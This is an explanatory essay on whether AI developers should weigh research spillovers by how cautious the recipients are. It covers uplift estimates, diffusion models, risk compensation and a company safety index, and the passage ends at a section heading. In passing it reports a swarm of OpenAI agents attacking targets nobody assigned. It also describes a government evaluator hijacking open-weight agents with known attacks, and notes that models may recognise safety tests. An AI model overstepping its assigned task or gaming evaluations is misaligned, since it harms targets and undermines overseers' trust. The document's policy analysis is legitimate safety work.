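# Weighting research spillovers by the caution of the AI developers who receive them

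## What is being weighted, and why

AI developers publish some of what they learn as papers, code and downloadable models, which any group with the means can use. This includes safety research, meaning work on making AI systems reliable and controllable. Some safety research also makes AI systems cheaper to build or better at their tasks, so a team that publishes a safety method may strengthen competitors it would not trust with the result. People who write about AI risk disagree over how much it should matter who those competitors are.

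Suppose a safety team at a large AI company finds a way to train a language model not to invent facts, and the method also makes one stage of training much cheaper. The team has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing may make other companies' models more truthful. It will also free up money and computing power that those companies can use to make their models more capable. Some of them test carefully before a release, and others hardly test at all.

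In February 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). They trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 12B to estimate whether a claim in the model's text was false and whether the model had successfully retracted or corrected it. They then used those estimates as rewards to train the model further. With the probes monitoring its output and picking the best of 32 attempted fixes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, though only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself becoming more truthful. Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the usual judge, a larger model with web search. *Features as Rewards* presents the technique as a way to train any behaviour that is expensive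 to check, so a developer with no interest in truthfulness could presumably use it for something else.

The team's problem is *spillover*, a gain in AI capability that research gives, intentionally or not, to developers other than those who did it. *Uplift* is the size of that gain for one developer, measured in months of progress. A developer with two months of uplift reaches in March the capability it would otherwise have reached in May. A *leader* is a developer at or very near the highest capability reached so far, and a *follower* is one further back that advances partly by using what the leaders have found. The *lead* is the distance between a leader and its nearest rival, in capability or in months.

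Months are a convenient but sometimes misleading measure of a country's lead in AI. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States' real advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power for AI, and that a research lead of a few months matters less. Publishing a method can erase that research lead without changing how much computing power each country has.

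Cheaper training also helps leading developers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of lower training costs. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance from a fixed budget (the performance effect). The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which developed it for training data. If all developers have equal access to an improvement, the biggest spenders stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling. They encounter dangerous capabilities first, and those capabilities spread as costs keep falling. But if a leader already uses its own method privately, it has already benefited, and publication can only help the others.

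*Caution* is how much speed or profit a developer gives up to lower the risk of serious harm, regardless of how much it writes about safety.

### Equal weights, or heavier ones for the careless

On the equal-weight view, a month of uplift counts the same whoever gets it, because the concern is how soon anyone builds dangerous AI, and any speed-up brings that day closer for everybody. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an undated post on the web forum LessWrong, gives the reasoning. Some efforts to reduce risk need calendar time above all: campaigning for a pause, raising money for a promising safety technique, building tools to verify how much computing power a rival is using. Faster AI progress leaves less time for these projects, which has much the same effect as removing people from them. The post's standard example of spillover is reinforcement learning from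 human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers meant it to make models behave as intended, and it made them more capable in general.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also rejects the common excuse that pushing capabilities does little harm if somebody else would do similar work shortly afterwards. It criticises the researcher Paul Christiano's defence of work on human feedback. Again, the objection is to acceleration itself, whoever benefits. But the LessWrong post briefly adds that open-source AI may be easier to push forward than the big companies' models and is "pretty dangerous also", which hints that speeding up some developers by a month does more harm than speeding up others.

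Equal weighting is also practical because the team doesn't have to rate its competitors and risk making mistakes or flattering itself.

On the caution-weighted view, a month of uplift is worse when it goes to a developer that takes more risks. *Stopping dangerous AI ideal lab behavior*, an unfinished draft about what a leading company should do, gives the rule as "Minimize sharing information or tools that accelerate incautious actors". It also says that slower progress towards dangerous AI would be better in general, all else equal. So the two views have much in common, since one can believe that every month of uplift does some harm and that a month does more harm when it goes to a careless developer. They disagree about whether the difference between developers is large enough, and visible enough, to act on.

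The case for thinking it large starts from the claim that a system's danger depends on how people build it as well as on how powerful it is. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes this claim the basis of his essay on regulation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, and that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, the same two months can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on the developer. But Amodei runs one of the leading companies, and leaders benefit from a rule that treats their rivals' gains as the dangerous ones.

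### Two reasons that can come apart

People who weight spillovers by caution usually have two concerns, which they seldom separate. One is the *direct effect*, the harm or benefit that comes from what the recipient does with the uplift. For example, a follower with weak safeguards might become more capable and release a more dangerous model. The other is the *effect on the lead*, the harm or benefit that comes from how leaders change their behaviour when their lead grows or shrinks. For example, a leader might cut its own testing short because a follower is catching up, even if the follower does nothing wrong.

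Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, includes both a direct effect and an effect on the lead. On the direct effect, it describes Chinese companies' safety practice as weaker than that of American ones, and points out that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, run and modify. On the lead, it warns that in a close race companies in both countries would feel pressure to release sooner and test less, and that governments might hesitate to regulate. This second effect would arise even if the Chinese companies were as careful as anyone. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both claims, which is a reason to look for other evidence on each.

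A recipient's caution and its distance behind the leading developer can point to opposite conclusions about the risk of a spillover. Uplift to a reckless developer two years behind may give many people access to a harmful tool, but it won't change the leader's plans. Uplift to a scrupulous developer one month behind does almost no direct harm, but it may frighten the leader into dropping a safety test. A team that looked only at the recipient's caution would worry about the first case and overlook the second, while a team that looked only at the lead would do the reverse.

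### The sum

Keeping the two effects apart gives a simple sum for the net harm of publishing, compared with not publishing:

net harm = the sum over developers of (uplift × weight) + (months of lead lost × harm per month lost) − benefits

The uplift is what each developer gains because the paper was published. If another group would soon have published the same thing, each developer gains only the time between the two publications. The company that did the research gets no uplift, since it has the method either way.

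The weight is the harm assigned to one month of uplift for a given developer, counting only the direct effect. On the equal-weight view, every developer has the same weight, and on the caution-weighted view, less cautious developers have higher weights. The weight cannot depend on caution alone, because a careless developer with a weak model and few users can do little damage.

Months of lead lost measures how much closer the nearest rival comes to the leader. Uplift to a developer in fifth place leaves it at zero unless that developer overtakes the one in second place. It can be negative if an outside group publishes something that only the leader has the resources to exploit.

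Harm per month lost is the extra risk a leader takes on when its lead shrinks by a month. It is large if the leader would have used the month to pause for safety work, and zero if it would have gone at full speed anyway. Some people think most companies would go at full speed. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects the picture of developers who all want to slow down but feel forced to race. He thinks too many of them want to race.

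The benefits are whatever good the publication does, mainly safer models at the companies that adopt the method. Amodei counts on this when he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies adopt one another's published safety techniques. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to expect less benefit. Without regulation, adopting safety research is optional, so cautious companies adopt it and slow down while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. In the opening case, the method also makes training cheaper, and a reckless company is unlikely to pass up those savings even if it ignores the safety part.

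The sum could count the same harm twice. A careless follower's weight should include any harm it does after overtaking a leader that has paused, while the term for the lead should include the added risk when a leader never pauses because it fears being overtaken. The sum also treats every month alike, though a month gained just before a dangerous capability is reached probably matters more than one gained long before.

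### Bostrom on kinds of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, worked through most of these considerations early on and knew of no previous academic work that addressed them directly. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considers what happens in the long run if developers release their code promptly and publish freely about their algorithms and ideas. AI as a whole might advance faster, but Bostrom gives this little weight because he thinks somewhat more openness would change the overall speed only modestly. Developers would also end up closer together, because they would all have the same algorithms and differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom calls this a weighty consideration.

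An AI developer with a comfortable lead can pause to work on safety, and it can accept safety mechanisms that reduce performance, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower. A leader in a close race can do neither. If a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the AI itself works, the team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one, and a large enough field will contain at least one team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

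So Bostrom nearly reverses the equal-weight view, since he thinks total speed matters little and the distances between developers matter a lot. Whether openness is good then depends on what a developer is open about.

| Open about | What Bostrom expects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Science, algorithms, source code | Rivals draw level and the leader loses room to slow down | Harmful near the end, tolerable earlier |
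| Data | Much the same, though many data sets suit only one application | As for science and code |
| Safety techniques | Others can build safer systems, and outsiders can help | Good, if little else leaks out |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Values, goals, governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | Generally welcome |

The worry about openness on capabilities rests partly on a race model that Bostrom built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman.

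Openness about safety techniques seemed to Bostrom "unambiguously good", provided that it didn't bring too much openness of other kinds with it. That condition is a problem for the safety team with the cheap training method, because the method spills over by its nature. The allowance for early openness, which assumes that anything published long before advanced AI would have reached everyone anyway by the time it mattered, helps less than it did in 2017. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If so, research published now is unlikely to precede advanced AI by long.

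Bostrom's argument is mostly about how close developers are to one another, and much less about who they are, which fits its subject because an open release goes to everybody. A team that publishes can't choose its readers either. The caution of particular recipients can still change the team's decision, because some developers gain more from a given paper than others, and because the team may be able to share the method more narrowly, such as privately with a few companies it trusts. Bostrom warns whoever chooses those companies that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally safety-minded, whether or not they are.

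### Objections to weighting by caution

Diffusion, the movement of knowledge from leaders to others, makes it harder for one company or government to hold the power of advanced AI alone. Academic and independent safety researchers learn from the same publications as careless developers, so a rule that keeps a method from those developers also keeps it from the researchers. Leaders may also be no more careful than the rest. Amodei concedes that Anthropic has had less severe incidents like the one in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that the company calling for restraint is winning the race.

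## Estimating what each developer gains from a publication

Nobody can measure uplift directly, because nobody sees what a developer would have achieved without the publication. A team can still estimate it roughly for each developer likely to read its paper. The estimate depends on whether the developer already has the result, whether it has the staff, data and computing power to use it, and how soon it would have found the result anyway.

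### Three checks on each recipient

A developer that already has the result gains nothing from its publication. How easily outsiders can tell whether a developer has it depends on the technique. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI techniques from theft. Anyone could see that some companies had built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. The team then has to guess whether a rival has the trick, based on the quality of the rival's models and what its researchers have published.

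A developer may be unable to use a published result even if the result is new to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is of little use without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, and the same is true of a published recipe. Developers need fewer resources for methods they apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning, which small teams can use on models that others have released.

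Using a result also takes time. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, considers a company that instantly understands every innovation in a rival's new model. The company would still need a training run of perhaps three months to benefit, while the rival kept improving its models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced their own trial and error.

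The hardest thing to judge is how soon the developer would have found the result by itself. Rivals learn from a product launch that something is possible, even when the company explains little about how it works. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some trained with several times less compute.

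A developer's uplift from a published method is at most the time the method saves it or the time it would have taken to find the method alone, whichever is shorter. Suppose a method would put a developer four months ahead of where it would be without it. If the developer would have found the method alone in two months, publication gains it at most two months, because it could have done all the same things two months later. If finding the method would have taken a year, the limit is four months, because the developer could have carried on without it.

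### Turning a saving into months

For a method that makes training cheaper, a team can estimate its worth from how fast the field is moving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, and that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly fifteenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods. A saving is then worth the time that this growth would have taken to provide the same gain:

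months gained = 12 × ln(1 ÷ share of compute still needed) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

In the opening case, the safety method makes one stage of training cheaper. If that stage accounts for a fifth of the training bill and the method halves its cost, the whole bill falls by 10%. For a developer whose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that saving is worth about half a month. For a follower whose compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows sixfold, and the same saving is worth about 0.7 months. A given saving is therefore worth more months to a slower developer.

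The table below applies all three checks. The growth rates for the two large developers follow from the assumptions above, but the chances and search times are invented, and a real team would have to supply its own.

| Developer | Worth of the method | Chance it lacks the method | Time to find it alone | Expected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company that wrote the paper | Already in use | 0% | – | 0 |
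| Rival leader | 0.5 months | 40% | 3 months | 0.2 months |
| Follower that trains its own models | 0.7 months | 90% | 8 months | 0.6 months |
| Small group that only adapts other people's models | 0 (it never runs that stage) | 100% | – | 0 |

The follower gains more than the rival leader mostly because it is more likely to lack the method. This is also the main reason followers usually gain more from a paper than the company that wrote it. That company already has the result, other leaders have probably solved many of the same problems, and followers have the most left to learn.

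The formula assumes that a developer spends the savings on more training, and that training compute is what holds it back. The second assumption fits leading developers better than one might expect. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to each model's training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Techniques that spread across the whole field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates the growth, because the first top scorer in the data is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which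 was released after OpenAI's stronger GPT-4.

Further from the frontier, technique mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold, and Mertens and colleagues attribute the drop about equally to shared progress and companies' private methods. So a published efficiency gain may do little to help a follower catch up with the leaders, but may still let it build something that only leaders could build a year or two before. For estimating a careless follower's direct effect, what it can build matters more than whether it catches up.

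Some methods favour large developers instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute, though the estimate relies on extrapolation. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that progress of this kind is a bigger multiplier for models with more compute. If the safety team's method works better on larger models, the figure in the table should be raised for the rival leader and lowered for the follower.

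### A model of a follower catching up

The table treats one paper at a time. The economist Li Gan models the whole flow of knowledge from a leader to a follower, in a paper on whether rival countries could keep to an agreement to pause AI development. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's progress each month has two parts:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

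δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. A follower far behind advances quickly because it has a lot to copy. As it gets closer, it has less to copy, and once it draws level, it advances only through its own research.

If the leader stops completely and research speed stays constant, the follower takes ln(1 + u) ÷ δ to catch up, where u is the ratio of diffusion to its own research at the moment of the halt. For example, if a follower has been keeping pace six months behind and needs 12 months to close the gap, u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. The table measures capability in units of one month of the follower's progress before the halt.

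| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

If a developer with a six-month lead halts, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. It closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the last six.

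In Gan's full model, AI speeds up AI research and compute doubles every six months. The model gives a δ of 10.6% a month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. That 81% follows from the assumed six-month lag and 12-month catch-up, so it is not an empirical finding. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered both assumptions as judgments in *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of policy proposals from August 2026, and Gan says they describe a scenario. Small changes to them change the share a lot. With a 12-month catch-up and constant research speed, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

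The assumptions also make the follower's own research very weak, equal to what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. Real followers seem to be stronger. Epoch AI takes a tenfold disadvantage in compute as typical for the developers it calls compute-poor. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have about 32% of the leader's speed, compared with 13% in the main scenario. In the paper's variants on either side of 32%, diffusion supplies between 41% and 61% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower catches up in roughly eight or nine months.

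At the far end of the range, a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Gan assumes no diffusion to this follower, so comparing its time with 12 months shows the effect of compute alone. Withholding a paper from such a rival would make little difference to how long the lead lasts.

The model also gives a rough idea of how much publication policy could delay catch-up. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and in the simpler version a 10% cut adds about 0.6 months. Diffusion here covers every way knowledge spreads, including staff changing jobs. If a leader's papers accounted for a tenth of it, withholding all of them would add a little over two weeks, and withholding one would add a small part of that.

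The equation leaves out some factors that the three checks are meant to cover. Its diffusion rate doesn't depend on the follower's staff or compute, so a developer with hardly any chips would absorb knowledge as fast as one with plenty. Knowledge also flows only from leader to follower, whereas Epoch AI stresses that leading companies also read the academic literature and copy smaller rivals, especially those that release their models. A leader that publishes may get some of the benefit back when others improve on its work.

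### How fast techniques spread in practice

The most direct evidence would be a record of when each developer learned a technique and when it would have found the technique on its own. No such record exists, and the substitutes measure different things.

One substitute is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its combined index of benchmark scores. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. These figures help show who is close behind whom, but they can't show how much of a follower's progress comes from copying. In Gan's model, a follower that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion initially stays six months behind, and so does one that gets none of its progress that way but has half the leader's compute.

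The adoption of individual techniques is easier to trace. In May 2023 researchers at Google published grouped-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while generating text. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which dates many such innovations, lists it among those Meta used in Llama 3 (2024). The developers of Falcon, another open-weight model, credited the technique in their report before the end of 2023, and Alibaba did so in its Qwen2 report in 2024. Türkoğlu (2026) traces several of these adoptions in *The novelty exposed*. QK-norm, a small change that keeps training stable, appeared in 2023 but did not reach Alibaba's Qwen3 until 2025. Implementing it there takes two added lines of code and two changed ones.

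Borrowing of this kind is common among open-weight developers. Türkoğlu examined the code of language models in a widely used public library and found that 39 of the 48 designs added in 2025 took at least two of their three main components from another model, most often Llama. Part of this overlap comes from the library's practice, begun around 2024, of writing new models as edits of old ones. Borrowing also happens between competitors, not only from leaders to followers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, introduced a more compact way of storing what a model has read, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same technique in later models from its competitors Moonshot and Z.ai.

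Delays of several months to two years are upper limits on how long the knowledge took to travel, because a developer may read a paper the week it comes out and have no reason to use it until it trains its next model. These figures also come from developers who describe their designs, and mostly from changes to model architecture, which are easy to see in public code. Methods for preparing data or for training a model after the main run could spread at a different pace. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* notes that some innovations may hardly spread at all, because they depend on private data or on one firm's combination of models and hardware.

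Gan's assumed rate is at least in the same range. At 10.6% a month, diffusion alone would halve a fixed gap in about six and a half months. But for a decision about one paper, the useful number is how much sooner the method spreads if it is published. The examples of AlphaFold 2 and o1 suggest that this may be well under a year for a visible and valuable method. It could be much longer for an obscure training trick, in which case publication gives away more.

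### Who adopts the safety part

So far we have counted only the capability that developers gain from a paper. If the paper also contains a safety method, developers who read it may become safer as well as more capable, so we also need to estimate which of them will use the method.

The forum post that expects safety research to help reckless companies pull ahead builds its case on four premises:

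1. Companies with more capable AI improve faster, because they attract more investment and can use their own models to make better research decisions.
2. Cautious companies develop more slowly than reckless ones. Safety tests take compute, a failed test can mean weeks of retraining, and a careful company may turn down profitable contracts.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
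4. Without strong regulation, cautious companies adopt more of the safety measures that outside researchers propose.

If all four premises hold, each new safeguard helps the reckless companies take the lead, and by the first premise they then extend it. The leading company is then more reckless than it would have been without the research.

The author regards the second premise as perhaps the weakest, and also concedes that the top companies currently have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. That is some evidence that caution has not yet held companies back very much. The fourth premise is plausible for a demanding new test that can only delay a release, but much less plausible for a method that customers would pay for.

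Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made models far more pleasant to use, is the best historical example of such a method. When OpenAI tested it in 2022, human raters compared answers from models before and after the training, which is close to asking what a customer would prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF to illustrate how valuable a technique can be. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have improved both the usability and the alignment of every language model they trained from then on. Nearly every major developer, including the careless ones, later used some version of it.

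A useful test for the fourth premise is whether a company with no interest in safety would adopt the method anyway. RLHF passes this test, but methods pass it by making models cheaper or better, so the safety methods that spread most evenly are often the ones with the most spillover. A company can also adopt a technique without adopting its purpose. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever the raters reward, and a company can tell them to reward answers that keep customers coming back.

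If less careful developers did adopt safety knowledge, the benefit would depend on how fast everyone is moving. Gan runs scenarios in which the follower keeps going until its AI outperforms human scientists in every field, even if the leader gets there first. In the basic version, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. When both race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 99%, and it falls only to 94% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the leader pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the same adoption cuts the chance from 94% to 47%. These probabilities are high because Gan assumes that development is extremely dangerous, so only the comparison between them is informative. Safety knowledge helped far more when the leader had taken time to produce it and the follower had time left to use it.

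Gan also considers an agreement under which both countries pause for 36 months and the follower matches the leader's safety research. Here the model assumes that danger ends when the first country finishes, so the risks are much lower. Matching cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. It also makes the agreement more attractive to both countries, which in the example would willingly keep to it until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. But the model leaves out two effects that a team should worry about before publishing. Safety research may also improve capability, and the follower may speed up because its work has become safer.

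### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. An AI company might respond to a better safety method by releasing a more powerful model than it would otherwise have dared to.

A hypothetical company is choosing between a modest release, worth 10 to it if all goes well, and an ambitious one, worth 13. If there is a serious accident, it gets nothing. Before somebody publishes a safety method, the chance of an accident is 4% for the modest release and 30% for the ambitious one. The modest release is worth 9.6 on average and the ambitious one 9.1, so the company chooses the modest one.

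| Safety method | Accident risk, modest release | Accident risk, ambitious release | What the company chooses | Risk it ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 30% | Modest (9.6 against 9.1) | 4% |
| Halves the risk | 2% | 15% | Ambitious (11.1 against 9.8) | 15% |
| Cuts the risk by 90% | 0.4% | 3% | Ambitious (12.6 against 10.0) | 3% |

A method that halves the risk of every release almost quadruples the risk the company takes, because the company switches from the modest release to the ambitious one. The company is better off because it gets the extra value, but everyone else who might suffer from an accident is worse off. With these numbers, any cut in risk between about 15% and 86% makes an accident more likely than before. If the cut is smaller, the company doesn't switch, and if it is larger, even the ambitious release is safer than the modest one used to be.

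A reckless company that ignores the risk of accidents would have chosen the ambitious release even without the method. The method therefore cuts its risk from 30% to 15%, and the company does not offset this gain by switching to a more ambitious release.

The example is exaggerated because it offers only two choices. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition in AI, describes a more general model by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which competing companies trade safety against performance. People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets usually offset only part of the protection by taking more risks. In the model, competition can lead AI companies to offset all the protection from a safety breakthrough they all know about, leaving their systems as dangerous as before. A safety improvement can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling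 Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice.

In this model, safety improvements reliably reduce risk once companies reach the "performance boundary", where more capability is too expensive to be worth having at any level of risk. Companies that care little about safety are already there, but for those that have not reached it because they hold back for safety's sake, only a large improvement is sure to help. If Karnofsky is right that too many developers want to race, developers currently show little restraint that a safety method could reduce, so most of the method's benefit should remain.

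A reckless developer that adopts a safety method keeps the full safety benefit, while a careful one may offset some of it with a bolder release (risk compensation). This is a partial argument against weighting spillovers by caution. But the reckless developer is also least likely to adopt a method that requires any sacrifice. A team should therefore count a large safety benefit from careless recipients only when the method also saves them money or improves their product, and it must then count that uplift too. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement that helps researchers push the performance boundary would bring back some risk compensation, even among companies that were already going as fast as they could.

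Better safety knowledge is also more likely to lower total risk where the law limits the capability of models that companies may release, since they can't respond to the extra safety by releasing models above the limit. Some safety research doesn't make models safer by itself. For example, a test may show that a model is more dangerous than its developer believed, which gives the developer a reason to hold back if it cares about the result.

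## Judging how cautious each developer is

Two developers that get the same worrying test result may respond differently, one by delaying release and the other by going ahead. Outsiders can't directly observe how much speed or profit a developer would give up for safety, so a team deciding whether to publish has to infer it from what developers do, what they disclose and what goes wrong.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

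Evidence separates careful developers from careless ones only if careless ones are less likely to produce it. Suppose a team starts by thinking a developer is as likely to be careful as careless. The table uses invented percentages to show how two pieces of evidence would change the team's estimate.

| Evidence | Careful developers that have it | Careless developers that have it | Chance of being careful, with it | Chance of being careful, without it |
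|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published safety framework | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| A release delayed for months at visible cost | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Lacking one is a bad sign, but having one is only weak evidence of caution because almost any company can write one. A costly delay is strong evidence of caution. Most careful companies haven't recently faced a choice that required one, so the absence of a delay means little.

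The usual kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, starting with the hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What faking it would cost | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or contracts refused | Revenue and customers | The company may have had other reasons |
| Tests the developer doesn't control | Much of the work of making the model safer | Tests cover few dangers, and models may recognise them |
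| Access for outside evaluators | The risk of exposure | The company may edit what they publish |
| Incidents and how the company handled them | Embarrassment and legal trouble | A company that monitors little has little to report |
| Published test results | Some staff time | The company picks the tests |
| Safety frameworks | Writing a document | The company can rewrite it |

How much a sacrifice shows about a developer's caution depends on what the sacrifice was for. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks grades AI companies, recounts that Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. That was expensive, but the dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the refusal is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would delay a model that failed a safety test.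 Followers can make sacrifices too. The newsletter Inferential Gap describes a staged release by the Chinese developer Z.ai and a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" on research into how models work internally. Both would count for more than a published framework.

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, tried to hijack agents running on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 so that they would carry out an attacker's task instead of the user's. It used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. Z.ai had published no results on this kind of security test, so a team that relied on company disclosures would have had no evidence of how well the model resisted hijacking.

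The value of outside access depends on its terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists some of them. Some evaluators could publish without approval only after a model's release, and only about tests of the released version. OpenAI had the final say over which outside findings went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Some outside tests finished after staff were already using the model widely inside the company, too late to prevent harm from that use.

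### The Future of Life Institute's index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the institute collected evidence on nine companies until June 3. Its staff used company documents, research papers, benchmark scores, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. They sorted the material into 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment
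- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, whose model of risk compensation appears in the previous section. Each expert graded only the domains they knew, against absolute standards, and decided which indicators mattered most. An A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

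| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C- | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | No |
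| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe all have failing grades. The five American-owned companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, which gives some support to the claim in Anthropic's *2028* that Chinese safety practice is weaker. But Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than xAI, so a team that used nationality as a stand-in for caution would wrongly rank xAI above them.

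The ranking also changes with the domain. The "current harms" domain comes closest to measuring outcomes. It covers models' scores on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards resist attack, privacy, past incidents and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta in this domain, although Meta is well ahead of them overall. In risk assessment, which depends heavily on what companies disclose about their testing, Meta got a D+ and both Chinese companies got an F.

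The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. This is the first edition in which xAI did not answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers had other complaints about xAI, including that it had no procedure for deciding about release when a danger threshold is breached.

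The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It leaves out spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. This omission matters for spillovers because stolen weights give away far more than a published paper does.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share those worries. A panel that marked every company severely would still rank them correctly. But on some indicators, companies score better if they agree with the panel. These include whether a company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risk or have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Mistral's leaders play down such risks,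 so the company may lose marks for its opinions as well as its conduct.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Eight companies graded in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) were graded again in the next edition, in July. Four had a lower grade and one had a higher one. Four of the leading companies had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so a promise in a framework may be a poor guide to what a company will do when keeping it requires a large sacrifice.

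### What Chinese developers disclose

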